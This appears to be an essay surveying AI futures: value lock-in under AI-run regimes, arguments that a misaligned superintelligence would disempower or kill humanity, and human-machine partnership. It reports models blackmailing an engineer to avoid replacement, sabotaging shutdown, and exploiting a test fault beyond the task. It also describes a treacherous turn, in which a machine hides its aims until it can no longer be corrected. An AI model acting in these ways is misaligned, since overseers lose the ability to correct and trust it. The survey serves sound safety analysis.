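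Contentment is also a poor safeguard. Most subjects of Tegmark's dictator approve of it, perhaps rightly, but their approval gives them no way to change how they are ruled if it later governs badly. Approval could even stop being evidence of good government. MacAskill expects that most beings after AGI will be designed, and that a dictator could have them designed to endorse the regime. Such a regime would not need to watch its citizens, because it could be certain that they would never rebel.

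One possible remedy is a guardian that limits itself, like Bostrom's almost invisible enforcer of background conditions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes could change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The machine would then protect the voting procedure and leave the results to the voters. If they could also vote to change the machine's own rules, they would have real control while it obeyed them. Nobody could force it to obey, so the arrangement would last only as long as the machine stayed committed to it.

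### How a set of values could last for millions of years

An arrangement of power or values is locked in when nobody, inside or outside it, can change it any longer. Past rulers often wanted this but did not achieve it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make such ambitions technically feasible, because it would remove most of the reasons regimes have changed.

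They define lock-in in terms of probability. It happens when some important feature of the future is uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards. The definition covers human extinction, and also a dictator who could change the law tomorrow but almost certainly never will.

For values to last, a record of them has to survive. Writing preserves only a little of what an author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. With AGI, a government could store a whole mind that understood its constitution in detail and could apply it to new cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

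Keeping several copies of a digital record, and correcting any that disagree with the majority, can protect it against decay. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and a computer compares and repairs the copies annually. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 3 in a million. With five, it is about 1 in 100 million. With 21, a record of 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes) could last a billion years with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single error.

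The calculation assumes that faults are independent, but a meteor striking a data centre would cause many at once. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies around the Earth and eventually through space. They think the natural disasters most likely to threaten a civilisation would fill the air with dust and block the Sun for a few years. Well-prepared machines could survive that with another source of energy.

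Keeping the record intact is easier than making sure a working machine continues to follow it. A machine that governs has to learn about the world, and what it learns may change its values. Suppose its task is to preserve democracy, and a digital person who has made 1,000 copies of herself asks for 1,000 votes. The government could start a fresh copy of its original judge, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their rulings. If the rulings depended on the order of the arguments, something would have gone wrong.

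Other machines could do the routine work under supervision, with frequent resets to a tested state. If an argument kept changing the judges' minds, a very cautious government could stop them from hearing it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might survive if its guardians prevented progress in philosophy. At the extreme, the guardians could also halt technological and social change so that no unfamiliar case ever came up.

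A machine meant to serve people would serve them poorly by locking in a fixed set of values. The most reliable methods of preserving values also preserve mistakes, since a machine cannot always tell moral progress from drift. Some stability might still be worth having, to protect basic rights or to stop someone else from locking in something worse.

The remaining danger would come from other people or machines. A regime without rivals would face no invasion. Loyal AI soldiers and police would not join a coup, and they could outnumber any rebels. The regime would need enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or escaping into space. Only an alien civilisation might arrive already stronger than the regime.

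Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less sure that a machine's values could be kept from drifting, but think an institution could probably practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They also give at least a 20% chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible. They write much less about whether anyone would choose to use a dominant power's ability to create such stability.

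### From ten years in power to permanent power

MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin this century. He expects the variance in the value of the long-run future to shrink by about a third in that time, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model.

One reason to expect this is that a government need not start with permanent power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold on for 10 years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of lasting ten steps, which is more than 10,000 years. If the risk of failure also halved at each step, it would have about a 90% chance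 of never losing power. The outcome depends largely on whether the rulers can keep reducing the risk faster than new dangers appear.

People may start down this path for defensible reasons. An intelligence explosion could make biological weapons widely available, and a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop them. The same surveillance would help it stay in office. Leaders who believe in their values would also have a moral motive to stay, because they would not want fascists, or whoever they feared most, to take over later.

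MacAskill also thinks the end of ageing could help a dictator stay in power. He imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But the copies would help Stalin mainly because none of them would plot against him, and immortality alone might matter less than the example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

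*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of MacAskill's earlier book on the long-run future, calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from plastic to rigid. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill answers a similar objection by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot.

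The comparison to a roulette wheel slowing down holds only if the forces that change values stop. MacAskill gives reasons why they would. Rulers would no longer die, a world government would have no competitors, and inventors would eventually run out of major discoveries. If any of these failed, values might keep changing. Even under one ruler, officials and machines could compete for influence, and those with slightly different values might gradually win. Edmund Burke warned in 1790 that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. To survive without a means of change, a machine government would have to become so well informed, or so static, that Burke's warning no longer applied.

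### Whether the machine would keep its instructions

The arguments for durable benevolence assume that people can give a machine the values they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime seeking lock-in would find this easier than today's developers do, because human-level machines would be enough for its purposes and, without competitors, it could spend decades inspecting them. But the regime would first have to reach that position, possibly by winning a race using machines that nobody had time to inspect.

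The guardian would also have to pass its values on to the successors it built. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a chain of guarantees in which each AI refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will carry the same guarantee. The paper notes that steering AI reliably is already difficult and would presumably be harder across many generations. Engineers usually want to be able to change an AI's goals so that they can correct mistakes, but the chain would deliberately suppress that ability. It would also preserve malicious principles as faithfully as good ones.

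*Against Coercion* (2026) doubts that a superintelligence would keep principles imposed on it. It predicts that advanced systems trained by force to obey a written constitution will pretend to hold its values while looking for ways to delete or bypass it. It instead favours machines that come to value autonomy and creativity themselves, and that respect people who respect them in return.

The evidence does not justify so much confidence in this prediction. A machine would have a reason to escape its constitution only if it had some other goal, and successful training might leave it without one. But if the prediction is right, copying and error correction would not help, because they would preserve the pretence along with everything else. The alternative, letting a machine arrive at its own values, would also give people less say over the result, since those values might differ from theirs.

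## A single machine with aims of its own

A dominant machine would not have to hate people to displace them. If its makers had failed to give it the aims they intended, it might want something unrelated to people, who would be using land and energy that it could put to other uses. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out much of this argument, and he expanded it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. The argument has four premises:

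1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference.
3. Training may not give a machine the goals its developers intend.
4. Nobody can correct a dominant machine afterwards.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 95% each, the figure is 81%. People who find every premise plausible can therefore disagree a good deal about the conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is by far the most likely result if anyone builds a superintelligence soon.

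### Intelligence can serve almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could use the same skill to find a cure for malaria or to compute more digits of pi, and being good at computing pi would not make it abandon that goal.

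Bostrom argues that a machine might plan superbly without grasping moral truths, even if such truths exist and would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. He is answering the objection that a sufficiently clever machine would discover what is right and then do it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning to satisfy it.

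The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis, according to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, which itself accepts that the thesis might be right. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects more narrowly that people often use the thesis as though it showed that intelligence and goals have almost no connection in practice, when Bostrom's arguments show only that great intelligence and strange goals can go together.

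That complaint seems fair. Bostrom himself says the thesis concerns what is logically possible. He also thought a machine that cared only about pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is less clear now that developers train their systems on enormous amounts of human writing. The thesis means we can't rely on intelligence to make a machine kind, but how likely a machine is to have a bad goal depends on how people build it.

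### Most goals call for the same means

A machine whose goal is to calculate pi has reason to stay switched on, because it can't calculate anything once it is off. It also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would produce fewer digits with a different one. More computers and better technology for making them would also help. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the same reasons apply to a wide range of other goals.

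Even a machine with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake. If each check halves the remaining doubt, a machine that starts out 99% sure is about 99.999% sure after ten checks, and an eleventh would still help slightly. Unless checking has a downside or the machine has something better to do, it will always have a use for more resources.

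Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that if people built an easygoing machine that stops when a job is good enough, market pressure would lead companies to keep building more. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy machine might build an energetic one to do its work.

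In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book agrees that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity. But the reviewer objects that the book barely argues that a superintelligence must have such goals. According to the reviewer, most of the book's thoughtful critics imagine something closer to a much better ChatGPT, which would answer questions about cancer without having any goals for the next decade.

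Companies are also trying to build AI employees that carry out long projects by themselves, so superintelligent machines are less likely to be limited to answering questions. Still, a person can spend two years building a bridge without wanting to build as many bridges as possible. It is an open question whether training on long projects produces goals that outlast those projects, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

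### Training may miss its target

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considers how a developer might build a transformative AI with few new techniques. The developer trains one large neural network on many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and novels, and improves it with human feedback. Cotra argues that this path, the easiest one, probably ends in an AI takeover unless developers take specific precautions.

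Feedback rewards what raters can see. If a model writes a wrong but convincing report and nobody notices, it gets the same rating as an honest model, so training does not favor honesty in that case. The raters' mistakes may also matter more as tasks get harder, because a person can easily check a sum but may be unable to check a new reactor design.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be nearly impossible to train a machine to want what people want. The Argument's reviewer is unsure. Developers can make some behaviour very reliable, such as a chatbot's answer that two plus two is four. But chatbots have also discouraged vulnerable people from seeking help, against their developers' wishes. It is hard to tell in advance whether developers could make concern for human life as reliable as arithmetic, or whether they would keep failing, as they have with the harmful advice.

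Many leaders and researchers at the big AI companies disagree with the argument at this point. According to Amadori and colleagues, they accept that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could outmanoeuvre humanity, but expect to work out how to keep it under control in time.

### No second attempt

The Argument's reviewer compares people planning to trap a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning to steal biscuits. The children don't know that their parents can text each other, or that glue on a child's hands shows who spilled it. Adults might make equally basic mistakes against a machine that understood far more, and even a perfect plan would work only if people followed it.

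A machine that expected people to correct its aims would also have reason to hide them until people could no longer do so. Bostrom describes a pi-calculating machine that cooperates while cooperation yields the most digits, then turns on people once destroying them would yield more. He calls this a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of good aims, because a hostile machine waiting for its chance would behave well too.

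The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to have plenty of chances to correct mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares his reasoning, taken from a podcast interview, with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. LeCun expects AI breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead, and he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative ones. Yampolskiy argues that one failure could be final, so controlling a superintelligence permanently would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug.

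Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun's defence requires machines of roughly equal strength on both sides, so he is mostly denying that one machine would become dominant. His view fits the close race between developers so far, but it offers little help if one developer gets far ahead.

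### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Even if the whole argument is right, a machine that had already won could afford to be generous. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r at 6,400 km and d at 150 million km, that comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

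The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit. Separate collectors could move aside as Earth passed, but a rigid shell would need a permanent slot around the whole orbit, which would give up about r/d of the light, or 4 parts in 100,000. The machine might also want the Sun for its material. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and a machine needs mass to build computers. To spare Earth, it would then have to leave the Sun alone or light Earth some other way. But a machine that could settle the whole galaxy would give up only one star in 200 billion by leaving the Sun alone, an even smaller share than the light lost through the gap in the collectors.

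In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that keeping people alive would set the machine back more through delay than through lost sunlight. It would probably slow the machine's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the machine could eventually reach.

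### Whether the machine would pay

If sparing people would take so little of the machine's resources, very slight concern for them could be enough. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI might well be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. A billionth of the world's annual economic output is only about $100,000, and people spend far more than that on animals that can do nothing for them. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well, so some concern might survive even if their other goals went wrong.

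Greenblatt suggests that the machine might also spare people because it could one day meet aliens who cared about human survival and would reward it for having done so. Humans would have little to offer the machine themselves, but they would not need to take part in the deal.

The machine might even spare people for fear of being judged. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could suspect it was living in a simulation run by another one. It might see a one-in-a-million chance that a more powerful judge would take everything from a machine that killed the weak. If sparing people used a billionth of its resources, it would avoid an expected loss a thousand times larger than what it gave up. But the machine would have to think such a judge was more likely to reward mercy than ruthlessness, and it might have no idea whether that was true.

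Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's essay that a machine would still give something up by leaving Earth its sunlight, even if the amount is small. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault had. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that doesn't mean he would send it to any particular stranger. He would do so only if he wanted to, and a machine with no interest in people would have no wish to leave them the sunlight.

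Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could earn their sunlight through trade, because the usual argument for trade assumes that both sides go on existing. He imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours, so even the more productive country gains. But if Freedonia could copy its workers and put them on Sylvania's land, 50 hours of their work would produce about 58 hot dogs and 58 buns, which is worth far more to Freedonia than the hour it saves by trading.

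These replies refute the claim that people are safe simply because space is large, but not the claim that a machine with slight concern for people would spare them, which Yudkowsky accepts. It therefore matters a great deal that sparing people would take little of the machine's resources, if the machine cares about them at all.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that making a machine care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. For example, a machine might like having something human-like around but decide that it could make better companions out of the atoms in our bodies.

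Greenblatt puts the chance that such a machine would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, while a commenter on his essay would go no higher than 10 to 15%. Both estimates rest on little evidence. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and they evolved to be somewhat kind to weaker creatures without anyone intending it. Developers are deliberately trying to make machines kind to people, so a chance near zero is hard to defend. But a single example, produced by a very different process, is weak evidence for 85%.

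### Deaths during the takeover

A machine that has already won would lose little by sparing people. Before then, people have weapons, control the power supply and could build another superintelligence, which Soares considers the main threat they would pose. He thinks it would be easier for a machine to kill everyone than to protect everything it owned against whatever people built next.

Slight concern for people would do little to protect them at this stage. Suppose killing most people would raise the machine's chance of success from 98% to 99%. To spare them, it would have to value their lives at about a hundredth of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times the billionth that would be enough to save them later. A weaker machine would have more reason to kill, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. But it might also need human allies for a while, and so avoid a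 massacre that would turn them against it.

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. He thinks the fight for power would add many deaths but seldom kill everyone, and he gives only a small chance that the AI would actively want people dead. He describes his essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

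Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept odds like these. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, they write that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

### Extinction, a reserve and survival without influence

The machine could keep people alive but destroy their environment. For example, it might boil the oceans with waste heat and keep people in a shelter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food would take far more. The machine could also keep emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains that think as the originals did. Greenblatt thinks this might take as little as a trillionth of the machine's resources. He counts emulation as survival only if the people concerned would agree to it on reflection.

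A reserve might not hold people as they are now. In the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, as Amadori and colleagues recount it, the machine keeps engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in offices all day, reading reports on the machine's work and excitedly approving of it. Greenblatt would count a person as dead if a machine had altered them that drastically without their informed consent.

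A more generous machine might leave Earth alone, with its forests, cities and elected governments. People could be healthy and rich, yet have no say in what happened beyond the planet. The commenter on Greenblatt's essay shows how a machine's values could lead to this. Suppose the machine values a human life at 1 and a star at 1,000. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would not give those people even one star if it valued their use of that star at only 10.

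Amadori and colleagues treat permanent subjugation as comparable to extinction in scale and finality. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a machine that spares people to a doctor who saves someone from poison but leaves them paralysed. Treating the two outcomes as similar makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, because the machine controls nearly all of it whether or not people survive. But for people who expect to be alive at the time, the difference between dying and living quietly on Earth is very large. Both outcomes are disempowerment, and survivors would depend for the rest of their lives on the machine's concern, or on whoever was paying it.

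### What present models show about lasting aims

Developers have published several cases of models doing things that nobody asked for. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into other computers. One target failed to start because of a fault in the test, so the model searched the network, found a second fault and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the contents of the secret file it was meant to retrieve. In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces tenacity. But OpenAI set the goal, and nothing in the episode suggests that the model would have kept pursuing it after the task ended.

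Claude Opus 4's behaviour in a 2025 Anthropic test looks more like a wish to survive. The company gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that the model often tried to blackmail the engineer. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism. A lasting aim would explain such behaviour, but so would trying to finish the task at hand or imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine fights back.

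The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, they would need to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios says experts generally don't believe today's chatbots are plotting against people, although some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

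That conclusion is about what the systems can do. A model could have a lasting aim but be too weak to act on it, or it could have none while its successors acquire one when developers train them on projects that last for months. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has ever offered an unambitious person control of the universe, so that person's quiet life is little evidence of what they would do with it. Likewise, the behavior of a model that has never had the chance to take over is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

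Looking inside a model might help, since a machine's workings could be harder to disguise than its behaviour. Amadori and colleagues quote an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected such methods to diagnose problems reliably within five to ten years. In the same essay, he said that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

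## Humans and machines that need each other

A dominant machine might spare people out of slight concern for them, but people would be safer if the machines needed them. Several writers have described futures in which people supply something that machines lack, such as goals, a habitable planet or cheap labour. But the machines might not always need people, and being useful to them would not put people in control.

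### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) began with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree because its larvae feed inside the fig. Licklider hoped that people and computers would soon depend on each other in a similar way when they worked through a problem.

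He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he could then interpret at a glance. If a computer had done all of this preparation instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much work (1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7).

Licklider therefore gave the routine work to the machines, which would retrieve information, test hypotheses against data, run simulations and plot the results. People would set the goals, ask the questions, propose the hypotheses and judge the answers. They would also handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. This division leaves people in control, because they set the goals and can reject the results. But Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves open whether they would continue to do so.

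He distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The operators of those systems did the jobs that the machines could not yet do. They were also useful, but they were there mainly to help the machines and no longer took the initiative.

Licklider thought the partnership was probably a stage, and that machines might eventually do most thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider wrote that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Sixty-six years later, machines have taken over some of the work he assigned to people. He expected a human to remember who had published something relevant in 1947, and computers to be clearly secondary at recognising patterns.

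### Machines that need a cool planet

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock predicted that electronic beings would soon be thousands of times more intelligent than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no flesh. He did not expect a war between cyborgs and people, because the cyborgs would need living things to keep the Earth cool.

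Lovelock's reasoning comes from his Gaia theory, in which life helps regulate conditions on the planet. Plants and plankton remove carbon dioxide from the air, which lets more heat escape. Trees also cool themselves by evaporating water, and the NZ Herald reported that Lovelock compared a slate roof with a nearby conifer on a hot day. Machines would need to stay cool too, so they would have a reason to preserve forests and oceans.

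Wanting a cool Earth gives machines a much better reason to keep plankton than to keep people. People currently warm the planet by burning fuel and clearing forests, so a machine that wanted it cool might prefer it without them. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said that humans contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. But machines thousands of times more intelligent than humans would have little need for human intelligence to look after a forest.

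The cyborgs might not need the forest for long either. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* notes that they would probably also cool the planet with other kinds of geoengineering. A sunshade in space, for instance, would work with or without plants on the ground. Lovelock also expected cyborgs to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, which would make a century feel like a million years. In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, he conceded that they might not worry about the Sun eventually overheating the Earth, because it would seem so far away.

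Lovelock claimed only that the cyborgs would need organic life "initially at least". Even then, he thought people would have no more control over the cyborgs than a pet has over its owner. He also thought cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans the way Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future in which people stay in charge by deciding what work the machines do. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a central part of his thinking. He asks what tasks people want done and what kinds of system could do them, rather than imagining a machine mind with plans of its own. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services.

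LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines its basic unit, a service, as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation system might have more knowledge of chemistry and history than any scholar, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and then it would stop. It would not need goals for what readers did with the translation.

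AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing an algorithm, training a model, testing it and studying users' complaints. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these. AI services would then help to produce better ones, and progress could become very fast without any machine rewriting itself. The system that built a translator, for example, would be separate from the translator, so people could test the translator before releasing it.

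Once some of the services can develop new ones, together they can do anything that a general intelligence could. If nobody has automated some kind of surgery, a hospital can ask the development services to automate it. Yet no component needs a long-term aim, and Drexler argues that the whole collection need not behave like one agent either. He concludes that an agent able to modify itself and pursue open-ended goals would add little value.

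Suppose a city wants a bridge. One system discusses the request with officials in ordinary language. Another turns it into technical specifications, which the officials can revise. Other systems then generate designs, simulate them and score them, and the city chooses one. The officials do no engineering, but they know how much the city is willing to spend and whether its residents would mind losing their view of the river. Drexler therefore regards human oversight as a valuable part of design work.

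This gives people real control. But the bridge designer depends on the officials only because its makers built it to wait for a request, and unlike the fig tree, it loses nothing if no request comes.

An adviser far more intelligent than its client could also make the client's choice meaningless. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 to the client and plan B only 60, but the client has a 30% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B. An adviser trained to maximise what the client achieves will recommend B, because recommending B has an expected value of 54, compared with 30 for A. The adviser will also gain from any trick that makes the client more likely to accept its recommendation.

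Drexler would instead score each plan by what it would achieve if the client adopted it. The adviser would then rank A first and gain nothing from persuasion. But he admits that clients may prefer a more appealing adviser that gives worse advice, so competition could still favour manipulation.

### Why people build agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise, because customers generally want results. An investor, for example, would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to hold for a few microseconds.

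A human step also takes up a larger share of a job's total time as the machine gets faster. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of machine time and 6 minutes of human approval. Removing the approval saves about a tenth of the total. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its work takes 36 seconds, and a rival that skips the approval finishes eleven times sooner. Financial firms have already had to choose between speed and human approval. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and Gwern notes that no firm in that business could put many people in the loop and stay profitable.

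Gwern adds that agents should be better at thinking as well as acting. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a hard question will often learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting is useless.

Drexler had already accepted part of this, since he expected machines to make the fast decisions in missile defence and financial trading. But he thought leaders could keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. The United States, for example, planned its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy still allows for a very fast response. Drexler argued that if a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a list of excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one by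 instinct. In AI research, people could set the objectives and watch for danger without approving every step.

Gwern's argument shows that the ability to act makes a system more useful, but not that the system needs lasting aims. But some owners will want something more open-ended than a single task. A person might tell a machine to keep earning money for them indefinitely, with almost no supervision. Drexler concedes there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that somebody will probably build the agents unless others prevent it. He hopes the services available by then will be good enough at security to contain them.

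The agents that companies sold in 2025 and 2026 partly support both Gwern and Drexler. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the leading developers are trying to build agents because their users want them. Gwern was clearly right about the demand. But most of these agents work on assigned tasks, which makes them closer to services than to rulers. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects the internet to become an ecology of people, agents and data-collecting programs (*Import AI 441*, 2026). That also looks more like Drexler's many systems than a single mind.

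AI has also begun to contribute to AI research. The futurist John Smart (2026) cites OpenAI's announcement in February that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training. Drexler predicted that AI would take over such tasks, but he expected the system that builds a product to be separate from the product, whereas here they were versions of the same model. He also put less emphasis on the possibility that a few general models would supply most services, so that one fault might affect thousands of them.

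A narrow task also doesn't guarantee that a machine will stay within the limits its makers had in mind. OpenAI's o1, for example, searched the network for another way to get its file. Yudkowsky and Soares mention another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler still argues that people can steer superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. Nothing so far rules this out. But developers would probably have to choose this approach deliberately, because their customers keep asking for more autonomy.

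### How long human help stays useful

Chess is a small test of whether humans and machines can remain partners once the machines are better. After a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, players began to compete in teams of humans and computers. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Soon the computers did most of the playing, and even people who were not grandmasters could contribute a great deal by choosing among the moves the computers suggested.

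Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, such as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing the computer's opening moves. On this account, human judgement remained valuable for about ten years after a machine beat the best human player, and then became a weakness.

Human help may stay useful for longer in other fields than it did in chess. In chess the goal never changes, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can practise against itself millions of times. A hospital deciding which patients to treat first has none of these advantages, and people may disagree about what a good decision is. Human judgement could stay useful there for much longer, at least while the machines were trying to please people.

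Economists have a more general reason to think people would stay useful. Under the principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trading with machines even if the machines are better at everything. Suppose an hour of machine time yields 100 units of good A or 100 of good B, while an hour of human work yields 1 of A or 2 of B. To make one unit of B, the machine gives up one unit of A. The human gives up only half a unit, so it can make sense for the human to specialise in B.

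If the machine's owner pays 0.8 of A for each unit of B, the human earns 1.6 of A in an hour instead of making 1. The owner also gains, because making a unit of B by machine means giving up one unit of A. The owner will therefore never pay more than 1 of A for it, so the human can earn at most 2 of A an hour.

Now suppose a machine could produce 10 units of A with the land, energy and other resources that keep the human alive for that hour. The machine's owner can profitably pay up to 10 units for those resources, while the human has at most 2. The human is still better off working for the owner than making A alone, but the wages cannot buy what the human needs to survive.

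Better machines would make this worse. If the machine becomes ten times as productive at both goods, it still gives up one unit of A for each unit of B, so the human's highest possible wage remains 2. If the resources also yield ten times as much when a machine uses them, the human has to outbid an owner who can pay 100. Wages could fall further if machines can be copied cheaply.

People who owned the land would be much safer, because they could rent it out for nearly 10 units of A an hour or keep it and grow food. But their safety would then come from their property, as long as someone enforced their right to it, and hardly at all from their labour.

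People could also sell things that machines cannot make. Some listeners might pay for a song only if a living person sang it, so the cost of running a machine would not limit the price. But most of those listeners would presumably be other people, who would also need an income.

### Merging with the machines

If people cannot stay useful to the machines, they might try to become partly machine themselves. Smart thinks this "symbiotic fusion" has already begun. He expects people to have personal AIs that learn their values and eventually feel like extensions of themselves. He also expects millions of these AIs to push back if a central AI overreached. He compares the process to the domestication of animals, because people retire the AIs that don't suit them.

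Smart also takes comfort from the history of life, since cells did not disappear when bodies evolved, nor brains when culture developed. But he is describing life's networks, and he specifically denies that individuals or species last in the same way, so biological life could easily survive the arrival of superintelligence while humans died out.

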